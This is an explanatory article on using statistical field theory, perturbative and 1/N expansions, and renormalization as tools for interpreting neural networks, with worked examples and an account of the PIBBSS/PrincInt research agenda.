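# Field theory and perturbative expansions as tools for interpreting neural networks

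## Background: features, Gaussian integrals and effective theories

Statistical field theory is the branch of physics that studies large numbers of interacting random quantities, such as the atomic magnets in a piece of iron or the heights of points on a fluctuating membrane. It usually starts from a case that can be solved exactly, in which every quantity follows a Gaussian (normal) distribution, and adds the effects of interactions as a series of corrections. Physicists have applied this method to neural networks for some years, mostly to explain why networks perform well on data they have not seen; *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (Ringel, Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reviews that work. More recently, a group of physicists and alignment researchers has proposed using the same tools for interpretability, the study of what a particular trained network computes;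 *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) sets out their agenda. Most of the mathematics can be shown with a single random variable.

### What interpretability tries to recover

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. An input passes through a sequence of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. Each entry in such a list is a neuron. Developers design the training procedure that sets the weights, but nobody specifies the computation that the trained network performs.

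Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's computation from its weights and activations, ideally well enough to predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guesses. The results can be unexpected. In one of their examples, a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, learned a method based on Fourier transforms instead of adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood the method only after the network had learned it.

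Neurons are a poor starting point for interpreting a network because many of them respond to several unrelated things. So do attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text. Researchers therefore look for features. Greenspan and colleagues point out that "feature" can mean either a property of the input, for example that a sentence is in French, or the internal variable with which the network represents that property. In the second sense, a feature is usually a direction in the space of activations, and the component of the activation vector along that direction measures how strongly the property is present.

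Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by assigning them overlapping directions. For example, two neurons define a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions, but the plane can represent five features if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If one feature is active with strength 1, the readings for its two neighbours are cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The readings for the other two are negative, so a unit that sets negative values to zero removes them. This interference does little harm if features rarely occur together. In 2022, a team at Anthropic tested the idea by training tiny networks on artificial data with known features. The networks used overlapping directions when the features were sparse, meaning that each appeared in few of the inputs.

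A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the tool that came out of this. It is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector $a$ as a sum over a large learned dictionary of directions $d_i$,

$$a \approx \sum_i z_i d_i , \qquad z_i \ge 0,$$

with a penalty on the strengths $z_i$ that keeps most of them at zero. Many of the directions correspond to concepts that people recognise. The dictionary has no natural size, however. When researchers enlarge it, a direction for "scientist" may split into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer, and two SAEs trained on the same data can come out with different dictionaries.

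The sum never reproduces $a$ exactly, and the interpretation leaves out the remainder, whose average size is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose some direction carries a signal of size 1 on one input in ten thousand and zero on all others. Dropping it raises the mean squared error by only 0.0001, but the signal may determine what the model does on that one input. Alignment researchers worry about such cases because the behaviour they most want to exclude (deception, for instance) may be rare and may depend on small internal differences. Greenspan and colleagues object that current tools aim for good reconstruction or readability and offer no guarantee about what they miss. Physicists' methods are attractive here because physicists have long experience with discarding detail while still estimating the resulting error.

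### One variable

Take a random number $x$ and write its probability density as

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-S(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-S(x)}\,dx .$$

The function $S$, called the action, is minus the logarithm of the probability density, up to a constant. Kleiss opens the textbook chapter *QFT in Zero Dimensions* with this setting, in which space is a single point and the field, normally a random function, is a single random number. Papers on neural networks often use the term QFT (quantum field theory) to mean statistical field theory, where the weight $e^{-S}$ is an ordinary probability and the averages are over random draws. No one claims that anything quantum happens inside a network, but a particle physics textbook is useful here because quantum and statistical field theory share their algebra.

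The example for what follows is the action

$$S(x) = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{g\,x^4}{24}, \qquad g \ge 0 .$$

The quadratic part describes a Gaussian. The number $g$ is a coupling, meaning the coefficient of a higher-than-quadratic term. It measures how strongly the distribution departs from the Gaussian, and a positive $g$ makes large values of $x$ rarer.

At $g=0$ the variable is standard normal, and its variance fixes everything else. Odd moments vanish. The even ones, with angle brackets for averages, are $\langle x^2\rangle = 1$, $\langle x^4\rangle = 3$, $\langle x^6\rangle = 15$, and in general $\langle x^{2n}\rangle = (2n-1)(2n-3)\cdots 1$. These numbers count pairings: there are 3 ways to divide four objects into pairs and 15 ways to divide six. If the variance is $K$ instead of 1, each pair contributes a factor $K$. Wick's theorem extends the rule to several Gaussian variables with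 mean zero and covariances $K_{ij}$. For four of them,

$$\langle x_1x_2x_3x_4\rangle = K_{12}K_{34}+K_{13}K_{24}+K_{14}K_{23}.$$

A cumulant, which physicists call a connected correlation function, is the part of a moment that such products cannot account for. For a single variable with mean zero, the fourth cumulant is $\kappa_4 = \langle x^4\rangle - 3\langle x^2\rangle^2$. The general definition uses the generating function $\langle e^{Jx}\rangle$, where $J$ is a bookkeeping variable. The function's derivatives at $J=0$ are the moments, and the derivatives of its logarithm at $J=0$ are the cumulants. All cumulants of a Gaussian beyond the second are zero, so the higher cumulants of a distribution measure how far it is from Gaussian.

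Now switch on $g$. The average of interest is

$$\langle x^2\rangle = \frac{\int x^2 e^{-x^2/2}\, e^{-gx^4/24}\,dx}{\int e^{-x^2/2}\, e^{-gx^4/24}\,dx},$$

and for small $g$ one can replace the second exponential by $1 - gx^4/24 + \dots$. What remains is a set of Gaussian moments. To first order the numerator is $1 - 15g/24$ and the denominator is $1 - 3g/24$, so the ratio is $1 - 12g/24 = 1 - g/2$. Continuing in the same way yields the series that Kleiss gives,

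$$\langle x^2\rangle = 1 - \frac{g}{2} + \frac{2g^2}{3} - \frac{11g^3}{8} + \dots$$

This is a perturbative expansion, which starts from a solvable case and adds corrections in increasing powers of a small number. At $g=0.1$ the terms up to $g^2$ give $1 - 0.05 + 0.0067 = 0.9567$, and numerical integration gives 0.9556. The fourth cumulant, $\kappa_4 = -g + 7g^2/2 - \dots$, begins at first order in $g$, and the sixth begins at second order. A weak coupling therefore produces a nearly Gaussian distribution, in the sense that each further even cumulant is smaller by another power of $g$.

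### Diagrams as bookkeeping

The 12 in the first correction comes from pairing six factors of $x$, two from the quantity $x^2$ and four from the term $gx^4/24$. In 3 of the 15 pairings, the two factors from $x^2$ pair with each other, and these pairings cancel against the denominator. In the other 12, each factor from $x^2$ pairs with one of the four from $gx^4/24$, and the remaining two pair with each other.

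A Feynman diagram represents this as a drawing. The quartic term is a dot with four line-ends attached. One line enters the dot from the left, another leaves it to the right, and the two remaining ends join in a closed loop. Each dot contributes $-g$ and each line contributes the variance, here 1. We divide the product of these factors by the number of ways to rearrange the drawing without changing it, which is 2 because the loop can be flipped. This gives $-g/2$ without counting pairings.

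Three diagrams contribute at second order. One has two loops side by side on the same line, and another has one loop stacked on another. Each of these contributes $g^2/4$. The third has two vertices joined by three lines and contributes $g^2/6$. The total is $2g^2/3$.

Diagrams are unnecessary for one variable but save a lot of work with thousands. Each line then carries a covariance $K_{ij}$ and each diagram becomes a sum over indices, while the counting factors stay the same. Disconnected diagrams do not contribute to cumulants, which is why *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (Helias and Dahmen, 2019) describes the logarithm of the generating function as the generator of connected diagrams.

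### Where the series stops working

Adding more terms does not always help. The table compares the truncated series for $\langle x^2\rangle$ with numerical integration.

| Highest power of $g$ kept | $g = 0.1$ | $g = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.9500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.9567 | 1.167 |
| 3 | 0.9553 | −0.208 |
| 4 | 0.9557 | 3.569 |
| exact integral | 0.9556 | 0.751 |

The expansion fails at $g=1$, although the integral itself is well behaved there. The third-order answer gives a negative value for the average of a square, and the fourth-order answer is worse.

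A series of this kind is asymptotic. Any fixed number of terms becomes arbitrarily accurate as $g$ goes to zero, but at any fixed $g>0$ the terms eventually grow and the sum diverges. If the power series converged for small positive $g$, it would also converge for small negative $g$, where $e^{-S}$ grows without bound at large $x$ and the integral has no finite value. In the expansion of $Z$, the ratio of successive coefficients approaches $2n/3$ in magnitude at order $n$, so at $g=0.1$ the terms shrink until about the fifteenth and then increase. Lecture notes from a Cambridge course, which share Kleiss's title, *QFT in zero dimensions*, plot the partial sums of $Z$ for this case. The sums settle on the true value, with changes of order $10^{-7}$, and move away from it after about 33 terms. Field theories with spatial dimensions behave similarly, and *An SPDE approach to perturbation theory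 of $\Phi^4_2$* (2021) treats asymptoticity, rather than convergence, as the property to prove.

In practice few people get far enough to see the divergence, because the number of pairings becomes unmanageable first. Ringel and colleagues recommend perturbation theory mainly for polishing an answer that is already nearly right and for estimating where the Gaussian approximation breaks down. They add a third use, which is to sum one simple family of diagrams to all orders. The balloon diagrams show how well this can work. Let $v$ be the variance when every line may carry balloons, and every balloon further balloons. Then $v$ has to satisfy

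$$v = \frac{1}{1+gv/2},$$

and at $g=1$ the solution is $v = \sqrt{3}-1 \approx 0.732$, within 3 per cent of the exact value, at a coupling where the plain series is useless. Nothing guarantees such luck in general. Whether the chosen family dominates the diagrams left out depends on the problem.

### Integrating out a second variable

Suppose that a second variable $y$ is present and that nobody wants to know about it. Let the joint action be

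$$S(x,y) = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{M^2y^2}{2} + \frac{c\,x^2y^2}{4}.$$

If $M$ is large, $y$ fluctuates only a little, with variance close to $1/M^2$. The coupling $c$ links the two variables, and $x$ has no quartic term of its own. The Cambridge notes treat the version in which both variables depend on time, in *QFT in one dimension (i.e. QM)*; for single numbers the calculation takes one line. At fixed $x$ the action is quadratic in $y$, so the integral over $y$ is Gaussian, and it leaves an action for $x$ alone:

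$$S_{\text{eff}}(x) = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{c\,x^2}{2M^2}\right) = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{c\,x^2}{4M^2} - \frac{c^2x^4}{16M^4} + \dots$$

Integrating out $y$ means averaging over it and keeping only its effect on the remaining variable, $x$. This shifts the quadratic coefficient and introduces a quartic coupling, whose value in the notation of the earlier example is $g_{\text{eff}} = -3c^2/(2M^4)$. The next term is proportional to $x^6$ and carries another factor of $c/M^2$.

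With $c/M^2 = 0.1$, the exact value of $\langle x^2\rangle$ is 0.9578. Ignoring $y$ altogether gives 1, an error of about 4 per cent. Using the shifted quadratic term gives 0.9524, which reduces the error to 0.6 per cent, and adding the quartic term to first order gives 0.9589, which reduces it to 0.1 per cent. The size of $c/M^2$ indicates in advance roughly how fast the error falls. The expansion of the logarithm is valid only when $x^2$ is below $2M^2/c$, which is 20 here, so the short description is wrong for the rare very large values of $x$.

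The field's vocabulary extends this example to more variables, arranged on some scale, such as from slowly to rapidly varying or from large to small variance. A cutoff is the point on that scale beyond which a description no longer includes the variables individually. An effective field theory keeps the variables before the cutoff and as many couplings as a stated accuracy requires. In the example, the effective theory keeps $x$, with a shifted quadratic term and a quartic coupling, and gives $\langle x^2\rangle$ to about one part in a thousand.

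Renormalization makes the step repeatable. Each round averages over the finest remaining variables and then rescales the rest, so that the new description has the same form as the old one and differs only in the values of its couplings. Physicists call the change in these values from round to round their flow.

The central limit theorem is the simplest example. Suppose we have many independent copies of the variable $x$ with $g=0.1$, for which $\kappa_4 \approx -0.074$. We group them in pairs, replace each pair by $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$, and integrate out the difference $x_1-x_2$. Because the cumulants of independent variables add, each round multiplies the $n$th cumulant by $2^{1-n/2}$. The variance therefore stays the same, while the fourth cumulant halves each round, to −0.037 and then −0.018, and its magnitude is below 0.0001 after ten rounds. If the variables had a small nonzero mean, it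 would grow by a factor of $\sqrt2$ each round.

A coupling is relevant if its influence grows under repeated coarse-graining, as the mean's does, and irrelevant if its influence shrinks, as the fourth cumulant's does. The variance does neither, so it is marginal. A fixed point is a distribution that a round of coarse-graining leaves unchanged, and the Gaussian with mean zero is a fixed point of this procedure. Very different starting distributions converge to it, which is why so many different systems look the same at large scales.

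"Irrelevant" is a technical term here, and which details are irrelevant depends on what one wants to predict. The coarse description does not include quantities built from the difference $x_1 - x_2$, because the first round averages that difference away. To use these methods on a network, one has to choose the observable before asking which details are irrelevant to it.

### Kernels and very wide networks

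Let $u$ and $v$ be two inputs to a network, and let $f(u)$ be its output, taken as a single number. Training starts from random weights, so before training $f$ is a random function, or field. Halverson (2025) stresses in *Oxford Lectures on Physics for AI* that averages are taken over the random choice of weights.

A kernel is a function $K(u,v)$ that measures how similarly a network treats two inputs. The first example is the covariance $K(u,v) = \langle f(u)f(v)\rangle$ of an untrained network whose average output is zero. A kernel has eigenfunctions $\phi_k$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, defined with respect to the density $p$ of the data by

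$$\int K(u,v)\,\phi_k(v)\,p(v)\,dv = \lambda_k\,\phi_k(u),$$

and any reasonable function is a sum $f(u) = \sum_k f_k\phi_k(u)$. If $f$ is Gaussian, its action is

$$S[f] = \frac12\sum_k \frac{f_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

This is a sum of one-variable actions at $g=0$, one for each eigenfunction, so the coefficients $f_k$ are independent with variance $\lambda_k$. The eigenvalues also provide a scale for setting a cutoff.

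Very wide networks are Gaussian for the reason just seen in the central limit theorem. A network with one hidden layer of $N$ neurons computes

$$f(u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot u),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function and the $a_i$ and $w_i$ are random weights. This is a sum of $N$ independent random functions, and as $N$ grows its distribution approaches a Gaussian one. Statisticians call a Gaussian distribution over functions a Gaussian process, and the kernel of this limit is the neural network Gaussian process kernel, or NNGP kernel. Often there is an explicit formula for it. Ringel and colleagues quote the one for the error function as $\sigma$. Two inputs with correlation 0.5, each scaled so that its squared length equals its number of components, produce random outputs with correlation 0.47. In a deeper network the same formula applies again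 at every layer. The limit exists for convolutional networks with many channels and for transformers with many attention heads as well, though practical networks rarely reach it, and at finite width a fourth cumulant of order $1/N$ survives.

The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, describes training instead of the starting point. Gradient descent changes each weight $\theta_i$ a little in the direction that lowers the error. When it does so on account of a training example $v$, the output at another input $u$ moves too, by an amount proportional to

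$$\Theta(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f(u)}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial f(v)}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

This is true of any network at any moment, and the kernel computed from the gradients of an actual finite network is the empirical NTK. In general it depends on the random starting weights and changes as training proceeds. In the limit of infinite width with the scaling above, it does neither. Training on squared error then has an exact solution: averaged over starting weights, the prediction at $u$ is

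$$\bar f(u) = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}\Theta(u,u_\alpha)\,(\Theta^{-1})_{\alpha\beta}\,y_\beta ,$$

where $u_\alpha$ are the training inputs, $y_\beta$ the correct answers, and $\Theta^{-1}$ the inverse of the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. The formula reproduces every training answer and interpolates between them with a kernel that was fixed before training began. Eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues are the ones the network learns fastest.

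In lazy learning, the kernel stays almost fixed during training, each weight barely moves, and the hidden layers keep the random features they started with. In feature learning, the kernel adapts to the data. Halverson objects that a fixed kernel hardly amounts to learning in the usual sense. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), Roberts, Yaida and Hanin show that infinitely wide networks of this kind cannot learn representations of their inputs, and they use corrections in powers of $1/N$ to recover representation learning. Other ways of scaling the weights preserve feature learning even at infinite width. Feature learning matters for interpretability because the directions that researchers hope to find inside a language model are learned from its data, and a network that stayed at its Gaussian starting point would have none of them.

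## What the physics-based agenda asks of a description

The researchers who want to bring field theory into interpretability do not claim that trained language models are nearly Gaussian. Lauren Greenspan and Dmitry Vaintrob started the discussion in January 2025 with a blog post, *Renormalization Redux*. Vaintrob explained in the comments that a Gaussian model captures only correlations in the data. He considers it an accident that such a model can learn MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He pictures a trained network as a stack of descriptions from coarse to fine. The descriptions need not be Gaussian, but the difference between one and the next might be simple enough for field theory. He expects the finest description to be close to Gaussian.

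Analysts who explain a layer's activations with SAE features usually report the size of the part the features leave unexplained. Vaintrob proposes fitting at least a nearly Gaussian distribution to this remainder, which would describe how its parts vary together as well as how large they are.

One reader doubted that statistical methods could handle a system whose parts have specialised. The reader asked whether field theory, given chemical readings from every small volume of a tiger in shuffled order, could reveal the animal's cells and tissues or only its overall thermodynamics. Vaintrob replied with an analogy to semiconductors. Physicists describe the regular crystal with an averaged theory, treat the few impurities nearest to the point of interest one by one, and average over the distant ones. A similar description of a network would treat a few specific circuits (groups of components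 that together carry out a step of the computation) individually and average over the others. Vaintrob hoped this would work but had no worked example from a network.

### Who does the work and who pays

In March 2025 PIBBSS, the AI safety organisation where both authors worked, turned the idea into a funded programme. Its *Call for Collaboration* offered researchers from physics and other fields $5,000 to $10,000 a month for projects lasting a few months to a year. A companion document, *Opportunity Space*, listed four lines of work and opened two of them: building toy networks in which the right coarse-graining is known beforehand, and developing unsupervised tools that find features better than SAEs do. PIBBSS postponed the other two, safety guarantees and tests on large real-world models, because they depend on the results of the first two.

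The organisation has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. Six of the twelve people who wrote the February 2026 position paper belong to it, and the others work at universities and institutes in Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Canada. In July 2026, PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID* announced an in-house research division. Several of the division's leaders first came to PrincInt as paid affiliates, and it has three teams. Vaintrob's team works on learning theory and tries to predict what structure forms in a network during training. Andrew Mack's team builds tools to find that structure and intervene on it. Ari Brill's team makes synthetic datasets with a known structure, which the other two teams can use to check their theories and tools.

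The division has received grants from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and from two philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving. It is part of a wider programme that also includes academic groups. PrincInt's *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability* describes an April 2026 workshop on this programme and announces a forthcoming roadmap for the programme's research.

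### Coarse-graining by the network and by the analyst

A network that labels a photograph "cat" has discarded nearly all the information in the photograph. Greenspan and colleagues call this implicit renormalization, whether it happens during training or while the network processes an input. They call it explicit renormalization when an analyst's tool does the same to the network afterwards.

Their clearest example of the implicit kind is the diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures in small steps. Suppose that one pattern varies from picture to picture with variance 100 and another with variance 0.01. Noise of variance 1 hides the second pattern but leaves the first visible. Raising the noise level therefore removes features in order, usually fine texture first and overall composition last. The designers impose this order through the training procedure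 but do not specify how the network represents each level. Greenspan and colleagues warn that the parallel with physics is incomplete, since diffusion acts on individual samples and is approximately reversible, whereas a renormalization flow changes the description of a whole ensemble.

Language models have no such built-in order. One possible scale is the length of text over which a feature persists, since topic and speaker stay the same over long stretches while grammar changes from word to word. The eigenvalues of a kernel provide another. The two scales may rank features differently, and Greenspan and colleagues regard relating them as a core problem for the agenda.

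The standard example of explicit renormalization is the size of an SAE's dictionary. Enlarging the dictionary splits directions into finer ones, much like increasing a microscope's resolution, but this doesn't show that the network itself uses the finer distinctions. Greenspan and colleagues want a tool to resolve no structure finer than the network has learned, though it may deliberately stop at a coarser level. PIBBSS compared SAEs to early renormalization in physics, an ad hoc fix that worked before anyone had a theory of why it did.

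Researchers have proposed width, depth, training time and the data as the scale along which to coarse-grain. Within the agenda, *Renormalization Redux* counted width among the scales of interest, but a year later Greenspan and colleagues excluded it, along with the learning rate and the size of an SAE. They called such quantities control parameters because they select the regime in which a network operates but do not order its features from coarse to fine. By that standard, the dictionary size in their leading example is not itself the scale. They expect the scale to be some combination of kernel eigenvalue, noise level, text length and position in the network, and say that finding it is part of the work.

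### What goes in and what comes out

Whatever the scale turns out to be, Greenspan and colleagues specify what any coarse-graining scheme for a network should take in and return. The inputs are

- a set of features, which may be directions in activation space, eigenfunctions of a kernel or other variables computed from the network;
- a scale that orders them, with a cutoff;
- one or more observables, meaning measurable quantities that the simplified description has to preserve, and an error budget that states how far each may move.

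The scheme should return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance to the observables, and a bound on the influence of everything it drops.

For example, suppose that four independent features describe a layer, and that the observable is a weighted sum of them that scores how strongly the model tends to refuse a request. The error budget allows a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.15 in this score.

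| Feature | Variance | Weight in the score | Contribution to the score's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.0016 |
| D | 0.01 | 3 | 0.09 |

The ranking depends on the observable, and for this one it is A, D, B, C. Dropping B and C causes a typical error of √0.0116 ≈ 0.11, which is within the budget. Principal component analysis, a common method that ranks directions by their variance, would keep A and B, and the error would be 0.30.

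A worst-case guarantee has to cover the largest possible error, not just the typical one. If B and C never stray more than five standard deviations from zero, dropping them can move the score by at most 5 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.7, more than six times the typical error. This calculation is easy only because the features are independent and the score is linear. In a real network, B might change the effect of D. Greenspan and colleagues would accept, as a minimum, a probabilistic statement that the dropped components have a small and quantified influence on the observables, given the coarse description.

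A lot depends on who chooses the observables. Another commenter on *Renormalization Redux* argued that an analyst can't work out what matters from the inside of a network alone. Even next-word probabilities are too detailed a standard, because a model may go off on a tangent and return to its subject, and a good approximation might leave the tangent out. People want to know the model's effect in the world, which is hard to measure. The 2026 specification deals with this by making the observables an input. Greenspan and colleagues suggest task performance, probes for behaviour relevant to safety, or structural properties of the activations. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest choice to the user, and the error budget doesn't protect behaviour that nobody thought to measure.

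A scheme can also satisfy the specification and return something no simpler than the original. Greenspan and colleagues take their example from the Ising model, a collection of atomic magnets that each point up or down and interact with their neighbours. When the magnets form a chain, summing over every second one leaves a shorter chain of the same kind. The old coupling $K$ and the new one $K'$ satisfy

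$$\tanh K' = \tanh^2 K ,$$

so a coupling of 1 becomes 0.66 and then 0.35. On a square grid the same operation produces couplings between magnets that were not neighbours and among groups of four, and each repetition adds more. The result is exact, but it has more interactions than the description it replaced. Deleting the extra couplings by hand makes it short again, at the cost of errors in the observables.

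Physicists avoid this by choosing schemes that keep interactions approximately local, meaning that distant parts affect each other only weakly. Doing the same in a network requires a notion of distance. Candidates include how close words or pixels are to each other in the input, closeness within the structure of the dataset, and similarity according to a kernel. If the chosen distance does not match how the network's parts interact, the coarse description may become as tangled as the one for the grid of magnets.

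### The missing regulator

The sharpest technical objection to *Renormalization Redux* came from a commenter who works in field theory, who pointed out that the authors talked of renormalization without naming a regulator. In particle physics, calculations often give infinite answers because they include processes at arbitrarily high energy. A regulator is the device that removes them, typically a cutoff $\Lambda$ on the energy. Suppose a calculation gives the strength of an interaction at energy $E$ as

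$$A(E) = g - b\,g^2 \ln\frac{\Lambda}{E},$$

where $b$ is a known number and $g$ the coupling in the original theory. The answer depends on $\Lambda$, which has no physical meaning, but nobody can measure $g$ directly either. If experimenters measure the strength at one energy $E_0$, the theorist can eliminate $g$ and obtain

$$A(E) = A(E_0) + b\,A(E_0)^2 \ln\frac{E}{E_0} + \dots$$

The cutoff has disappeared. The commenter uses "renormalization" to mean this second step, which makes no sense without the first. What is the regulator for a neural network, and what justifies it? The commenter suspected that the authors had 1/width and depth/width in mind, but objected that these might only count orders in a perturbative expansion rather than serve as regulators.

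The earlier two-variable example shows the difference. Integrating out $y$ was the choice of what to leave out, and $c/M^2$ measured how fast the corrections shrank. Such an expansion parameter does not determine which variables to drop.

In one reply, the authors pointed to lattice systems such as the Ising model, where physicists replace blocks of magnets with single ones and have considerable freedom in how they do it. They said that a network layer in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* plays the role of this blocking step, because it turns one probability distribution over neurons into another. But the commenter considered the lattice a regulator too. In the other reply, the authors named depth/width as one cutoff and a property of the data distribution as a second, and conceded that understanding how the two fit together takes more work.

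These replies name candidates for a regulator but don't give the justification that the commenter asked for. Infinities can't provide it either, because a network has a finite number of weights and all its sums are finite. In 2026, Greenspan and colleagues go somewhat further by making the cutoff a required input and suggesting where to look for a natural one, such as a gap in a kernel's eigenvalues or a group of directions in which the activations hardly vary. Such a gap would be evidence that the network itself treats some directions differently. In the second half of a renormalization step, physicists rescale their units. The quantities in a network have no units, and Greenspan and colleagues write that the principle behind any corresponding rescaling is currently unknown.

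### A toy model and a tool

The position paper ends by calling for two research products, called the toy model of renormalization and the general renormalization tool. The argument for them is historical. Anthropic's 2022 toy models of superposition drew on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from few measurements. Interpretability researchers then got the SAE from dictionary learning, a technique from the same field. By Greenspan and colleagues' account, SAEs entered mainstream interpretability less than a year after the toy-model paper. The evidence for SAEs was that they compressed activations more efficiently than principal components or random directions did, and that many of their features corresponded to concepts that people or automated graders could recognise.

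SAEs inherited the toy models' assumption that features are directions, but some networks represent information nonlinearly. SAEs can also miss features that are entangled with others, and a feature that statistically predicts a model's behaviour may play no causal part in it.

Researchers would use the toy model of renormalization to study scale, as the 2022 models were used to study sparsity. They would train small networks on synthetic data with a known hierarchy and study how features combine and coarsen. At its most ambitious, this work would lead to a theory of training and inference that provably bounds the influence of fine detail. The general renormalization tool would then apply the theory to real models and extract descriptions at an adjustable resolution. Greenspan and colleagues mention several possible forms for the tool, including a lattice-style blocking procedure applied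 to graphs of activations. They would like the tool to outperform SAEs on every criterion, but expect to start by formalising the renormalization-like behaviour of existing tools.

One success is limited evidence that the same approach will work again. The superposition researchers could state their hypothesis in a sentence and draw on a mature branch of mathematics. Renormalization is at least as mature, but physicists who use it know from the start what the scale is, and nobody knows what the scale is for neural networks.

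Greenspan and colleagues also list what may have gone wrong if discarding small components turns out to damage an observable. The scheme may order features along the wrong direction, its cutoff may be in the wrong place, or its measure of relevance may not match the detail that the computation needs. The remaining possibility is what physicists call a dangerously irrelevant coupling, one that shrinks under coarse-graining but still cannot be set to zero. The one-variable action shows how this happens if the sign of its quadratic term is reversed:

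$$S(x) = -\frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{g\,x^4}{24}.$$

The most probable values are now $x = \pm\sqrt{6/g}$, or about ±7.7 for $g = 0.1$ and ±77 for $g = 0.001$. For $g = 0$ there is no distribution. The coupling therefore matters more as it gets smaller. All four faults change the observable, so an analyst would need further experiments to tell them apart.

The position paper leaves both products to future work, and neither appears by name in the group's posts of July 2026. The closest work in those posts is Brill's synthetic datasets with a built-in hierarchy and the Mack team's tools, which look for features using a network's gradients and weights. PIRAMID describes the learning-theory team's work mostly in terms of mean-field theory, which approximates the influence of many units on each one by an average. That team hopes to complete a case study within months in which a statistic derived from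 a toy model predicts a change in what a realistic network can do. The data team aims to turn its datasets into a public benchmark for interpretability tools within a year.

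## Expanding in one over the width, with diagrams

Researchers have worked out the expansion in one over the width in more detail than any other part of the toolkit. It starts from the Gaussian limit of an infinitely wide network and expands in powers of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of neurons in each hidden layer. Most of its results describe untrained networks with random weights.

### How finite width creates interactions

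Before training, the output of the network with one hidden layer is a sum of independent random contributions $h_i$,

$$f = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N h_i, \qquad h_i = a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot u).$$

As in the central limit example, the cumulants of the $h_i$ add, and the prefactor multiplies the $r$th one by $N^{-r/2}$, so

$$\kappa_r(f) = N^{1-r/2}\,\kappa_r(h).$$

The variance ($r=2$) does not depend on $N$, while the fourth cumulant falls as $1/N$ and the sixth as $1/N^2$, so only the Gaussian part remains as $N \to \infty$.

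The terms of the action follow the same rule. For large $N$, the average $m = f/\sqrt N$ of $N$ independent numbers has a density close to $e^{-N I(m)}$, where the function $I$ depends only on the distribution of a single $h$. If $I$ contains a term $c_r m^r$, the action contains

$$N c_r m^r = c_r\,N^{1-r/2} f^r .$$

A linear network, $\sigma(z)=z$, is the easiest case to calculate. Let all weights be standard normal and let the input have length 1. Each $h$ is then a product of two independent standard normal numbers, with $\langle h^2\rangle = 1$ and $\langle h^4\rangle = 3\times 3 = 9$, so its fourth cumulant is $9-3=6$. The output has variance 1 and excess kurtosis $6/N$, which is 0.06 at $N=100$. (Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the square of the variance.) To leading order in each coefficient, the action is

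$$S(f) = \frac{f^2}{2} - \frac{f^4}{4N} + \frac{f^6}{3N^2} - \dots$$

The quartic coupling is negative, as it was after integrating out $y$ in the two-variable example, and it makes large outputs more likely. At $N=100$ this hardly affects typical outputs, but it raises the chance of an output beyond four standard deviations from 63 to about 100 in a million. The series converges only for $|f| < \sqrt N/2$, or five standard deviations here, so it does not describe the rarest outputs.

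The excess has a simple origin. Once the hidden weights are fixed, the output is exactly Gaussian, with variance

$$q = \frac1N\sum_i (w_i\cdot u)^2 .$$

This $q$ varies between random networks, with mean 1 and variance $2/N$. Two outputs that read the same hidden layer through separate random weights are uncorrelated, but they share $q$, so when one is unusually large in magnitude, the other tends to be large too. Field theorists call this dependence an interaction, and it vanishes at infinite width.

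### Depth against width

A deeper linear network repeats the step. Given the activations of one hidden layer, the neurons of the next are independent Gaussians whose common variance is the mean square of those activations. Every hidden layer therefore multiplies $q$ by an independent random factor with mean 1 and mean square $1+2/N$. After $\ell$ hidden layers,

$$\frac{\langle f^4\rangle}{\langle f^2\rangle^2} = 3\left(1+\frac2N\right)^{\ell} = 3 + \frac{6\ell}{N} + \frac{6\ell(\ell-1)}{N^2} + \dots$$

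| Hidden layers $\ell$ | Width $N$ | $\ell/N$ | Excess kurtosis | First-order term $6\ell/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.5 | 5.07 | 3.00 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 5.15 | 3.00 |

Networks with the same ratio of depth to width have nearly the same excess, because each additional power of $1/N$ comes with another power of $\ell$. The expansion therefore requires $\ell/N$ to be small. In *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, Hanin (2022) found the same pattern for a broad class of nonlinear functions $\sigma$, with terms of order $1/N^k$ often growing like $\ell^k$. He also proved that a simplified form of the exploding and vanishing gradient problem, an obstacle to training deep networks, occurs exactly when $\ell/N$ is large.

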